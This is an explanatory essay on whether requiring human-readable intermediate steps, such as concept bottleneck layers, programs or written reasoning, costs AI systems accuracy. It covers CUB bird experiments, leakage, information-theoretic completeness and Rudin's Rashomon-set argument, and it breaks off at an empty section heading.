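# The accuracy cost of requiring human-readable intermediate steps in AI systems

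## What a readable intermediate is and how its accuracy cost is measured

Most modern AI systems go from input to answer in one learned computation. A network that identifies birds, for example, takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs the name of a species, with nothing in between that a birdwatcher could check. Such a network is an end-to-end model, meaning that its developers do not require a readable step between input and answer. Other developers require their systems to first produce a value or a text that a person can read and check, and then compute the answer from it. That step is called a readable intermediate. It appeals most where a wrong answer does harm, because a doctor or an engineer can look for the place where things went wrong. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the answers less accurate, and by how much.

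Readable intermediates come in four main kinds. The simplest is a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak, yes; black wings, yes; white belly, no", from which a second stage picks a species. The second is a program. Asked how many days lie between 3 March and 20 April, a language model can write a line of Python that subtracts one date from the other, and an interpreter runs it and returns 48. The third is a symbolic plan, a sequence of steps in a fixed formal vocabulary. If a blue block is on top of a red one and a robot has to put the red one in a box, the plan might be unstack(blue, red), put-down(blue), pick-up(red), put-in(red, box). The fourth is written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the prose and arithmetic that a language model writes before its answer, such as "five tickets at 12 dollars make 60, the coupon takes off 10, so the family pays 50".

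The four differ in their executor, which is whatever uses the intermediate to produce the answer. A program's executor is an interpreter, which runs it exactly as written. With written reasoning, the language model that wrote it is also the executor, and nothing forces the final answer to follow from that reasoning. People also disagree about what makes such text readable. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ask for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have used inconsistent definitions, some asking whether a weak checker can reject bad answers and others whether a human can follow the text. Readability is easier to define for concept lists, since each entry has a name and a value.

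### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design for concept lists is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn an ordinary neural network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the human label for its concept.

In Koh and colleagues' bird model, an image network g takes a photograph x and outputs 112 scores, one for each attribute on a fixed list ("black wing", "curved beak" and so on). A label predictor f then uses these scores to predict the species. It is a single linear layer, which multiplies every score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each of 200 species, then picks the species with the highest total. The full model is f(g(x)). The scores are called a bottleneck because f never receives the photograph,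 so all the information it uses about the bird has to pass through them. Task accuracy is how often the model gets the species right, and concept accuracy is how often it gets the attributes right.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts.

- In independent training, g learns to predict attributes from photographs while f separately learns to predict species from the true attribute labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions for the first time.
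- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. This lets f adapt to attributes that g predicts badly.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number that the developer picks. A large λ holds the scores close to the human labels. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the model turns into an ordinary end-to-end one. For birds Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 0.01.

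A person can also correct the model while it is running, which researchers call an intervention. Suppose a crow sits in bright sun, and g scores "grey wing" high and "black wing" low, so f answers "gray catbird". A birdwatcher who cannot name the species but can see that the wing is black sets "black wing" to present and "grey wing" to absent. f then runs again on the corrected list and may change its answer to a crow. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the dataset's own labels, replacing whole groups at a time (all the wing colours together, say), and only for parts visible in the photograph. Species accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected.

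How well interventions work depends on how the model was trained. They helped the independent model more than the other two, which makes sense because its label predictor was trained on true attribute values, and a correction supplies a true value. The sequential and joint models pass on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there is no obvious number to enter to mark an attribute as present. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. When they rebuilt the joint model to pass on probabilities, interventions worked better, but species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. So even within one architecture, a choice that makes the intermediate easier to correct can lower accuracy.

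### The CUB bird dataset

The photographs come from a collection usually called CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It holds 11,788 images of 200 species, gathered from the photo site Flickr. For each image, crowdworkers recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Much of what researchers believe about concept models is based on this dataset. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on such models published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them. The next most common dataset appeared in 22.

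Few of those experiments use all 312 attributes. The crowdworkers were not bird experts, and one might call a belly red and another call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs are marked as having black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped any attribute that remained in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

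The vote removes noise, but it also changes what the labels mean. A crow photographed from the front is still labelled with the typical crow tail, and a female with different plumage is labelled with the majority's colours. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original per-photograph labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They also point out that, because all photographs of a species share one set of labels, a model that recognises the species by any means can get every concept right by looking up that species' list, without using the beak or the wing in the picture. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model detects the concepts in each photograph.

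### Leakage

Leakage is information in a model's concept scores beyond what the named concepts mean. For example, the true value of "black wings" is either yes or no, and it is yes for crows and for many blackbirds. The model's score can be any number between 0 and 1, so a jointly trained model could settle on 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. A person reads both scores as "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the two birds apart.

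*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes leakage about the task, as in this example, from leakage about other concepts, where the score for the wings carries information about the beak. In both cases, a score leaks only if it carries information beyond what the concept itself provides. Black wings are a clue to the species, so a score that carries only that clue does not leak.

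Some designs include a side channel, a route by which information about the photograph reaches the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. It might be a few hundred additional, unnamed units. Developers add one because the named concepts seldom cover everything that distinguishes one species from another. Leakage or a side channel can raise species accuracy, which lowers the measured accuracy cost of the readable step, but the named concepts then account for less of the answer.

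### Measuring the cost

The accuracy cost is the accuracy of an end-to-end model minus the accuracy of a model with a readable intermediate, with data and resources matched. A negative result means that the readable step helped. Nearly all of the difficulty in measuring the accuracy cost is in matching the two models' data and resources.

In Koh and colleagues' bird results, the accuracy cost depends on the baseline. Their joint CBM named 80.1% of the test birds correctly. Their "standard" model, which has the same layers but was trained without the attribute labels, reached 82.5%, so the accuracy cost is 2.4 percentage points. Removing the narrow 112-unit layer from the standard model made almost no difference. Their multitask model, which learns species and attributes from the same image features without using one to predict the other, reached 83.8%, which raises the accuracy cost to 3.7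 points. The multitask model is arguably the better match on data, since it and the CBM both learned from the attribute labels, while the standard model had only the species names.

Baselines can also be mismatched in age. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Many newer concept models are built on a large pretrained image encoder, so the natural control is a plain linear classifier on the same encoder. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) use this control in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. It isolates the effect of the concept layer but leaves out any accuracy the developers could have gained by retraining the encoder.

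Caltech warns on the CUB dataset's official page that its images overlap with ImageNet, the photo collection on which many vision networks are first trained, so a network may already have trained on some of the test images. The overlap should inflate both models' scores if they start from the same pretrained network, but if they start from different ones, its effect can be mistaken for a cost or benefit of the readable step.

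With language models, the problem is more often unequal compute. Each written word takes another pass through the network, so a model that reasons at length before answering uses more compute than one that answers at once. A gain in accuracy may come from that extra compute rather than from the words.

Sometimes the baseline also produces readable reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring it. Kirchner and Chen's method trains a language model to write mathematical solutions that a small checking model can verify. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this method reached about 60% accuracy on grade-school problems, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. This gap is known as the legibility tax. Because the 80% model also writes out its reasoning, the gap measures the accuracy lost by making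 the text easy to check and is weak evidence of how much is lost by producing text at all. Kim and Lee add that their own version of the checkable model, which scored 22.3% against a baseline of 57.0%, wrote its proof without reasoning first, and that this may explain part of the loss. They instead had one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the finished solution in checkable form, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. The rewritten text may be useful to a reader, but it is produced after the answer, so it is not an intermediate in the sense used here.

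The last requirement is evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate. A multitask bird model lists attributes next to its answer, but changing "black wing" to "red wing" doesn't change the species, because the model doesn't use the listed attributes to predict it. Models with a proper bottleneck can fail in less obvious ways. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts of one popular type of CBM with random strings of letters and still got above 85% on a 100-class image benchmark. When the concept layer and the label predictor are both linear, their weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier regardless of what its concepts are called. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that add a concept layer to a finished network, where learned concepts were only marginally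 more accurate than random projections of the same size.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, test a side channel directly by replacing its content with a value that does not depend on the input and counting how often the answer stays the same. A score of 100% means that the side channel never changed an answer. The test cannot detect leakage inside the concept scores or show that the score for "curved beak" came from the beak. Saralajew and colleagues treat the second problem as a separate failure with its own practical consequence: if the score tracks the general look of a species, a birdwatcher who corrects it gives the label predictor a number that means something else.

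The accuracy cost, which is measured without human help, is easy to confuse with the "gain" defined by Skirzyński and colleagues. The gain is the accuracy of a concept model after people have corrected some of its concepts, minus the accuracy of an end-to-end model. A concept model can be two points less accurate than the end-to-end model before those corrections and more accurate after them.

### Two opposed claims

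Some researchers argue that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a "myth", based mainly on experience with data whose features are already meaningful. The similar argument for concept models is that they need not lose accuracy if their concepts hold all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer, a condition called completeness. Koh and colleagues also reported seeing no trade-off between high task accuracy and high concept accuracy on their two tasks, birds and knee x-rays.

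The other camp expects structure chosen by people to limit what a model can learn. A well-known source of that expectation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research by the reinforcement-learning researcher Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in their own understanding of the problem, gained in the short term, and then lost to general methods that used more computation. A list of 112 bird attributes is also built-in human understanding, though the essay is not about readable steps as such. Koh and colleagues recall that end-to-end networks likewise overtook the early concept models of around 2009. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

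The two claims do not directly contradict each other. Rudin denies that a loss of accuracy is necessary, and a concept model that is less accurate on one dataset cannot refute that, since someone may yet find better concepts. Sutton's claim is about what happens as computation grows. He accepts that human knowledge helps at first, so a concept model that matches its baseline at one size and one budget does not refute his claim either.

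## Theory: when a concept layer loses no information

The argument that concept models need not lose accuracy depends on their concepts being complete. Information theory defines completeness exactly and gives a formula for what a concept layer loses when its concepts are incomplete. The formula assumes ideal predictors, which can learn any function and have unlimited data. Real models are not ideal, so a concept layer can perform worse or better than the formula implies.

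### Entropy and log loss

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and the species of a bird has about 7.6 if 200 species are equally likely. For an answer Y whose possible values y have probabilities p(y), the entropy H(Y) is the sum of p(y) × log₂(1/p(y)) over all y. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If X is a photograph of a bird and Y is its species, H(Y|X) is 0 when every photograph is clear enough to identify the species, and higher when some are too blurred to tell a crow from a raven.

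Mutual information, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C), is how much learning X reduces that uncertainty when C is already known. Neither can be negative, because an ideal predictor can ignore a fact that doesn't help.

These quantities correspond to log loss, a common way of scoring predictions. A model gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. For example, a model loses 1 bit if it gave the true species a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it gave it 25%. *On Experiments* (2025) derives that the lowest average loss any predictor can reach from X is H(Y|X). A predictor reaches this minimum by outputting the true probabilities given X.

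Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) also argue that log loss is the natural choice, in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. Their one requirement is, roughly, that processing the data must not increase the measured benefit of extra information. They prove that for answers with three or more possible values, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a scaling factor. For yes-or-no answers, other measures also meet it.

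### The cost formula

Let X be the input, C the concept values and Y the answer. The best predictor that receives only the concepts has a log loss of H(Y|C), and the best predictor that receives the input has H(Y|X). The cost of the concept layer is the difference. Subtracting H(Y|X,C) from both parts leaves the difference unchanged and turns each part into a conditional mutual information:

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = [H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)] − [H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)] = I(Y;X|C) − I(Y;C|X)

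The term I(Y;X|C) is the omitted information, meaning what the input reveals about the answer beyond what the concepts do. If two gulls differ only in leg colour and the concept list has no entry for legs, the difference is visible in the photograph but missing from the concepts. Completeness means that this term is zero.

The added information, I(Y;C|X), is what the concepts reveal about the answer that the input does not. It is zero when a network computes the concepts from the photograph, because anyone with the photograph could run the same network. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the rule that no computation on X can increase the information X holds about Y. A concept model working alone can therefore match the ideal end-to-end predictor but not beat it.

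A person who supplies concepts can know things that the input does not contain, in which case the added information is positive. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested for this using emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The input X was the nine values used by a standard risk score. The researchers paired patients with nearly identical values and randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those values, the swapped decisions should fit the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, even though the risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. So a person can be less accurate than a model and still give it information that it lacks.

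This is one way a model with corrected concepts can outperform an end-to-end model. In Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray task, a model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Replacing two predicted concepts with a radiologist's readings cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, compared with 0.44 for the end-to-end model. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so their readings may include judgement that the pixels alone don't determine. But the end-to-end model is not an ideal predictor, and the readings may reflect something visible that it missed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

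The results on the CUB birds have a simpler explanation. All birds of a species share the same voted labels, so correcting an attribute with those labels partly reveals the species. Koh and colleagues call their own bird results optimistic, partly because of these shared labels.

### An example with two lamps

Suppose a photograph shows two lamps, each on half the time and independently of the other. The concept layer records only whether the left lamp is on. An end-to-end model has access to both lamps and can answer any question about them perfectly, so H(Y|X) is 0 and the cost is H(Y|C).

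The first question is whether both lamps are on, which logicians call AND. If the left lamp is off, the answer is no. If it is on, the answer depends on the right lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half, so the concept layer loses 0.5 bit on average. The best possible accuracy is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%.

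If the question is instead whether exactly one lamp is on (XOR), the answer depends on the right lamp, whatever the left lamp shows. A concept layer that records only the left lamp therefore loses a full bit of information about the answer, and the best possible accuracy is 50%.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula that confirms both accuracies. It codes yes as +1 and no as −1, averages the answers for each value of the concept, and takes the absolute value of each average. The best accuracy is one half plus half the mean of these absolute values. They are 1 and 0 for AND, which gives 75%, and both 0 for XOR, which gives 50%.

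| Question | Uncertainty before seeing anything | Bits lost by recording only the left lamp | Best accuracy by guessing | Best accuracy from the left lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the left lamp on? | 1 bit | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Are both on? (AND) | 0.81 bit | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Is exactly one on? (XOR) | 1 bit | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Completeness depends on both the concept set and the task. A list of attributes that is complete for naming a bird's species may be incomplete for telling its age.

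The AND row also shows that information can reduce uncertainty without raising accuracy. Knowing about the left lamp removes 0.31 bit of uncertainty, but the best possible accuracy stays at 75%, which always answering "no" already achieves. Similarly, a concept layer can lose information without lowering the best possible accuracy. If the lost detail would only have moved a patient's risk from 10% to 30%, the best guess is "healthy" either way. Completeness guarantees that an ideal predictor loses no accuracy, but it isn't always necessary for that.

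### The completeness score

Researchers usually want a number rather than a yes or no. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define one:

completeness score = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy)

Suppose chance accuracy is 10%, the full model reaches 90%, and the best predictor that uses only the concepts reaches 70%. The score is (70 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.75, so the concepts preserve three quarters of the model's advantage over chance.

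Yeh and colleagues designed the score to explain an already trained network. They cut the network at a middle layer and compute concept scores from that layer's activations. A second, small network then learns to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, and the rest of the original network turns the rebuilt activations into an answer. In practice, "best accuracy" means the best accuracy achieved with this small network. They say the score can also measure how well concepts explain a dataset, independent of any particular model.

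The score depends on the full model's accuracy and on the definition of chance. A weak full model makes its concepts look complete. If the full model in the example reached only 72%, the same concepts would score 0.97. For the AND question, the left lamp scores 0.5 if chance means flipping a coin, and 0 if it means always giving the most common answer.

Yeh and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the answer is the XOR of many independent fair bits, meaning that it is yes when an odd number of them are on. The score is 1 when all the bits are included as concepts and falls to 0 if any one is left out. Few natural tasks depend this much on every concept, but the example shows that a nearly full list of concepts does not guarantee nearly full accuracy.

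### Three conditions for losing nothing

"The concepts are complete" can mean that the true concept values contain enough information to predict the label, or that the values the model predicts do. A real concept model can match an ideal end-to-end model only if its predicted values contain that information and its label predictor is flexible enough to use it.

Predicted concepts may not be enough to determine the label even when the true concepts are. CUB is a nearly pure example. With the voted labels, a bird's true attributes identify its species as long as no two species share the same list. A linear label predictor is enough, since it can count how many attributes match each species' list. Yet Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential models identified only 76.0% and 75.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for the standard model. The loss must come from errors in the predicted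 attributes, which can accumulate over a long list, or from how the label predictor handles those errors.

Because of leakage, predicted concepts can be sufficient for a task even when the true concepts are not. For example, a model's score for "left lamp on" could be 0.1 or 0.2 when the left lamp is off and 0.8 or 0.9 when it is on, with the higher value in each pair meaning that the right lamp is on. Rounding the score always gives the correct state of the left lamp. But a flexible label predictor can use the exact score to recover the state of both lamps and answer the XOR question perfectly, even though the true "left lamp on" concept has a completeness score of zero for that question. So high concept accuracy and high task accuracy together are not evidence that a concept set is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having when concepts are incomplete, as long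 as corrections still work.

The label predictor can limit accuracy even when the concept layer loses no information. For example, a linear label predictor that sees both lamps and has to predict their XOR gets at most three of the four combinations right, whatever its weights. Under log loss, its best strategy is to ignore both lamps and output 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as if it saw neither lamp.

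*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds this limit into its definitions by replacing H(Y|X) with the lowest log loss that any predictor in a chosen family can reach. The two are equal if the family contains every possible predictor, but a smaller family makes some information unusable. For example, an encrypted message holds as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to the internal layers of networks, which can encode the answer in a form too tangled for a simple predictor to extract.

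The label predictor's flexibility also seems to affect how much correcting concepts helps. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small nonlinear predictor in their knee model with a linear one, accuracy before corrections barely changed, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

### How a concept layer can help a limited model

The data processing inequality no longer holds for predictors of limited power. Suppose a network computes a new concept, "the lamps differ", from the two lamps. This adds no information in the ordinary sense, but a linear label predictor that receives it predicts the XOR label perfectly, and its loss falls from 1 bit to 0. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. A readable step can therefore increase accuracy, even without human input.

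Limited data can have the same effect. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of the input, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They compared how far an independent concept model and a standard model each fall short of the best possible error. With many training examples, the ratio of the two shortfalls is at most

((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

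where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and answers ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is 0.1, so the concept model's shortfall is at most a tenth of the standard model's. The reason is that concept labels tell the model which few directions in the input matter. On the knee x-rays, a sequential concept model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it.

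That analysis assumes complete concepts, but Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, drop the assumption in another linear setting, where each concept is a direction in the space of image features. Part of the concept model's expected error shrinks as the concept list gets shorter. Another part is proportional to what the concepts miss, and its weight grows with the number of training examples. A short, slightly incomplete list can therefore reduce error when there are few examples but increase it when there are many. This resembles the pattern in Sutton's essay, with data growing instead of computation.

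### Why completeness is hard to certify

In the lamp example, the probabilities are known, so we can calculate what the concepts leave out. With real data, researchers have only a sample. The concepts are complete exactly when the answer and the input are statistically independent given the concepts. The obvious approach is to test for this independence and treat a rejection as evidence that something is missing.

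*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), by Shah and Peters, proves that no test of conditional independence can work in general when the conditioning values are continuous, as predicted concept scores usually are. If a test wrongly rejects complete concept sets at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, it also detects any given incomplete set at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

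An ideal test for completeness would compare photographs with identical concept scores but different pixels, but exact matches almost never occur. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) describes the resulting blind spot, in which every incomplete case has a complete counterpart that the test can't distinguish from it.

Yes-or-no concepts don't necessarily avoid this problem. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that it depends on how often the same combination of values recurs, whether or not the values are continuous. A list of 112 yes-or-no attributes has about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations, far more than CUB has photographs. Majority voting makes combinations recur, but only by removing the differences between birds of the same species.

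These results do not rule out all testing. Kim and colleagues build valid tests by assuming that similar conditioning values go with similar probabilities. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers tests whose false-alarm rate only has to settle at the right level as data accumulate. Every such test still has some cases of dependence that it almost never detects. But Sutherland also constructs one that, with enough data, almost surely detects any dependence above a threshold the researcher chooses. Researchers can therefore detect large omissions in principle, but without further assumptions they cannot establish that nothing is missing.

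In practice, researchers compare a model trained on the inputs with one trained on the concepts. Apart from sampling error, a trained model's log loss can only overestimate the ideal loss, and it may do so by different amounts for the two models. A tie therefore doesn't establish that the concepts are complete, because the end-to-end model may be poor. If the concept model does worse, concepts may be missing or the label predictor may be too simple. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to trail opaque networks, and infers that their concept sets lack information. That is plausible, but a linear label predictor could cause some of the gap.

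Fixing the family of predictors in advance makes the problem easier. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from a sample if the family is not too complex. The error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. A researcher can then estimate how much usable information the concepts lose for linear label predictors, for example, but not for every possible predictor.

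Espinosa Zarlenga also gives practical reasons to expect incompleteness. Labelling many concepts for every example is expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need. For example, a dataset with no label for "scales" will make it hard to recognise reptiles.

### Complete but unreadable

A researcher can always make a concept set complete by adding more concepts. In the extreme case, every pixel is a "concept", and the layer loses no information because it reproduces the whole photograph. But the list becomes too long for people to check well before that point. At two seconds per entry, reading 112 attributes takes under four minutes, while reading 10,000 takes more than five hours.

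Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar recommend the smallest set of concepts that is complete enough. They suggest judging a new concept by how much it changes the predicted probabilities of the answers, given the concepts already in the set. This can fail when concepts matter only in combination. In the XOR question, neither lamp helps on its own, so a procedure that starts with an empty set and adds one concept at a time would reject both.

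A short complete list need not be readable either. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts that scored 0.97 for completeness on a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One concept was plainly about bad films, with frequent words such as "worst", "awful" and "waste". Another, with "movies", "like", "see" and "character", is much harder to name. They warn that when concepts score highly but make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something difficult to explain. A network that identifies 200 bird species could in principle number them and write each number in binary. This would take only eight yes-or-no units, which allow 256 combinations, and the units would be complete for naming the species even though none of them described a feature such as a wing or a beak.

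## Theory and tabular data: whether an accurate interpretable model usually exists

Completeness determines whether an ideal predictor loses accuracy by working from concepts. In practice, developers usually want to know whether their dataset allows a model that people can read and that is about as accurate as the best available. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, where each example is a row of named values, such as a defendant's age and number of previous arrests. People can already read those inputs, so the remaining question is whether the rule that turns them into an answer can be simple too.

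### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin argues that researchers assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability far more often than they demonstrate one. She cites a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that places learning methods along a smooth curve from accurate to explainable. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on any experiment. Comparisons of real models often use outdated methods to build the simple ones. Older tree methods, for example, choose one condition at a time, so they can end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When a small tree performs poorly, the cause may be the method used to find it rather than a limit on how accurate small trees can be.

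Rudin claims that on structured data with meaningful features, a simple model often performs about as well as a neural network, once the analyst has prepared the data properly. The simple model can be logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted to a probability) or a short list of rules.

One example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

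(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, a further rule is added only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list has similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs. But COMPAS is a weak baseline for measuring an accuracy cost, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed no worse than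 black boxes.

Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid shows a different benefit of readable models. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms that the team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. By interpreting the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This doesn't show that readable models are more accurate than black boxes on the same data, since the team could also have retrained a black box on the corrected data.

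Researchers had observed that simple models do well before this debate began. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap can still matter. If a complex model beats guessing by 40 points, a simple model with 90% of that advantage is 4 points behind.

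### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin's explanation for these results starts from the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a chosen class that satisfies

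L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where L is the error on the training data and θ is a tolerance that the researcher picks. If the best decision tree is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set consists of all trees with an error of 21% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

The informal argument is that a large and varied set of accurate models probably includes a readable one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a more careful version. Suppose a wavy curve fits the data well, and so does every curve within a certain distance of it. If that distance is large enough, some of those curves will be smoother and simpler.

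This works only if the simple class can closely imitate the complex one. A two-level decision tree can imitate a network that detects whether exactly one of two lamps is on, but a linear model can't, however many accurate networks there are. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) states that a trade-off arises when no interpretable model is in the set of accurate models. A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain an interpretable model but isn't guaranteed to.

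Semenova, Rudin and Parr also found that enlarging the model class, by allowing deeper decision trees or higher-degree polynomials, first lowered the training error and then made little further difference on all 52 datasets they tried. This supports the idea that moderate complexity is often enough within those two families, but the experiment doesn't compare them with neural networks.

### Why noisy data might favour simple models

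In many problems about people, the inputs don't determine the answer. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently because one of them finds a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-step argument that this kind of noise leads to large Rashomon ratios.

1. Noise in the labels makes each model's loss more variable.
2. Higher variance makes results on the training data a less reliable guide to results on new data.
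3. The analyst notices this during validation and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best one.

To check the first step with numbers, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The model is now wrong on 26% of cases: those where it was wrong before and the label stayed the same (0.1 × 0.8), plus those where it was right before and the label flipped (0.9 × 0.2). If the loss is either 0 or 1, its variance at error rate e is e × (1 − e), so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

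Noise also has a more direct effect: it makes models harder to tell apart by accuracy, though it does so by making all of them worse. By the same arithmetic, a second model that was wrong on 15% of cases is now wrong on 29%, so the gap between the two has shrunk from 5 points to 3. If the tolerance is 4 points and the first model is the best in its class, the second was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is inside it afterwards.

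Semenova, Chen and colleagues tested the fourth step on 19 datasets and found that the Rashomon ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more features. They also added label noise to 12 datasets and found that the number of trees in the Rashomon set of small decision trees grew on average.

They acknowledge that the link between noise and Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. The fourth step also doesn't show that a simple class is accurate, because the Rashomon ratio compares each model only with the best in its own class. For example, a class might contain only two models, "always yes" and "always no", and be tested on data where half the answers are yes. Both models are equally good, so the ratio is 100%, but their accuracy is 50%. Evidence of accuracy has to come from the third step, in which the analyst finds that the simpler class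 does at least as well on validation data.

The theory also does not cover every dataset. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a paper on the same research programme, concedes that it is easy to construct cases with extremely small Rashomon sets. Rudin's 2025 paper therefore limits the claim to cases where the data are noisy enough and the simpler class of models approximates the complex one well enough. It also acknowledges that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks, which Rudin classes as non-noisy because, for example, whether a given photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance.

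Whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman saw one because he had in mind linear models and the tree methods of the time. A linear model can only represent the risk of reoffending as rising or falling steadily with age. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so it can represent a risk that falls and then levels off. People can still understand the model by reading each curve separately.

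### Interpretability as a constraint

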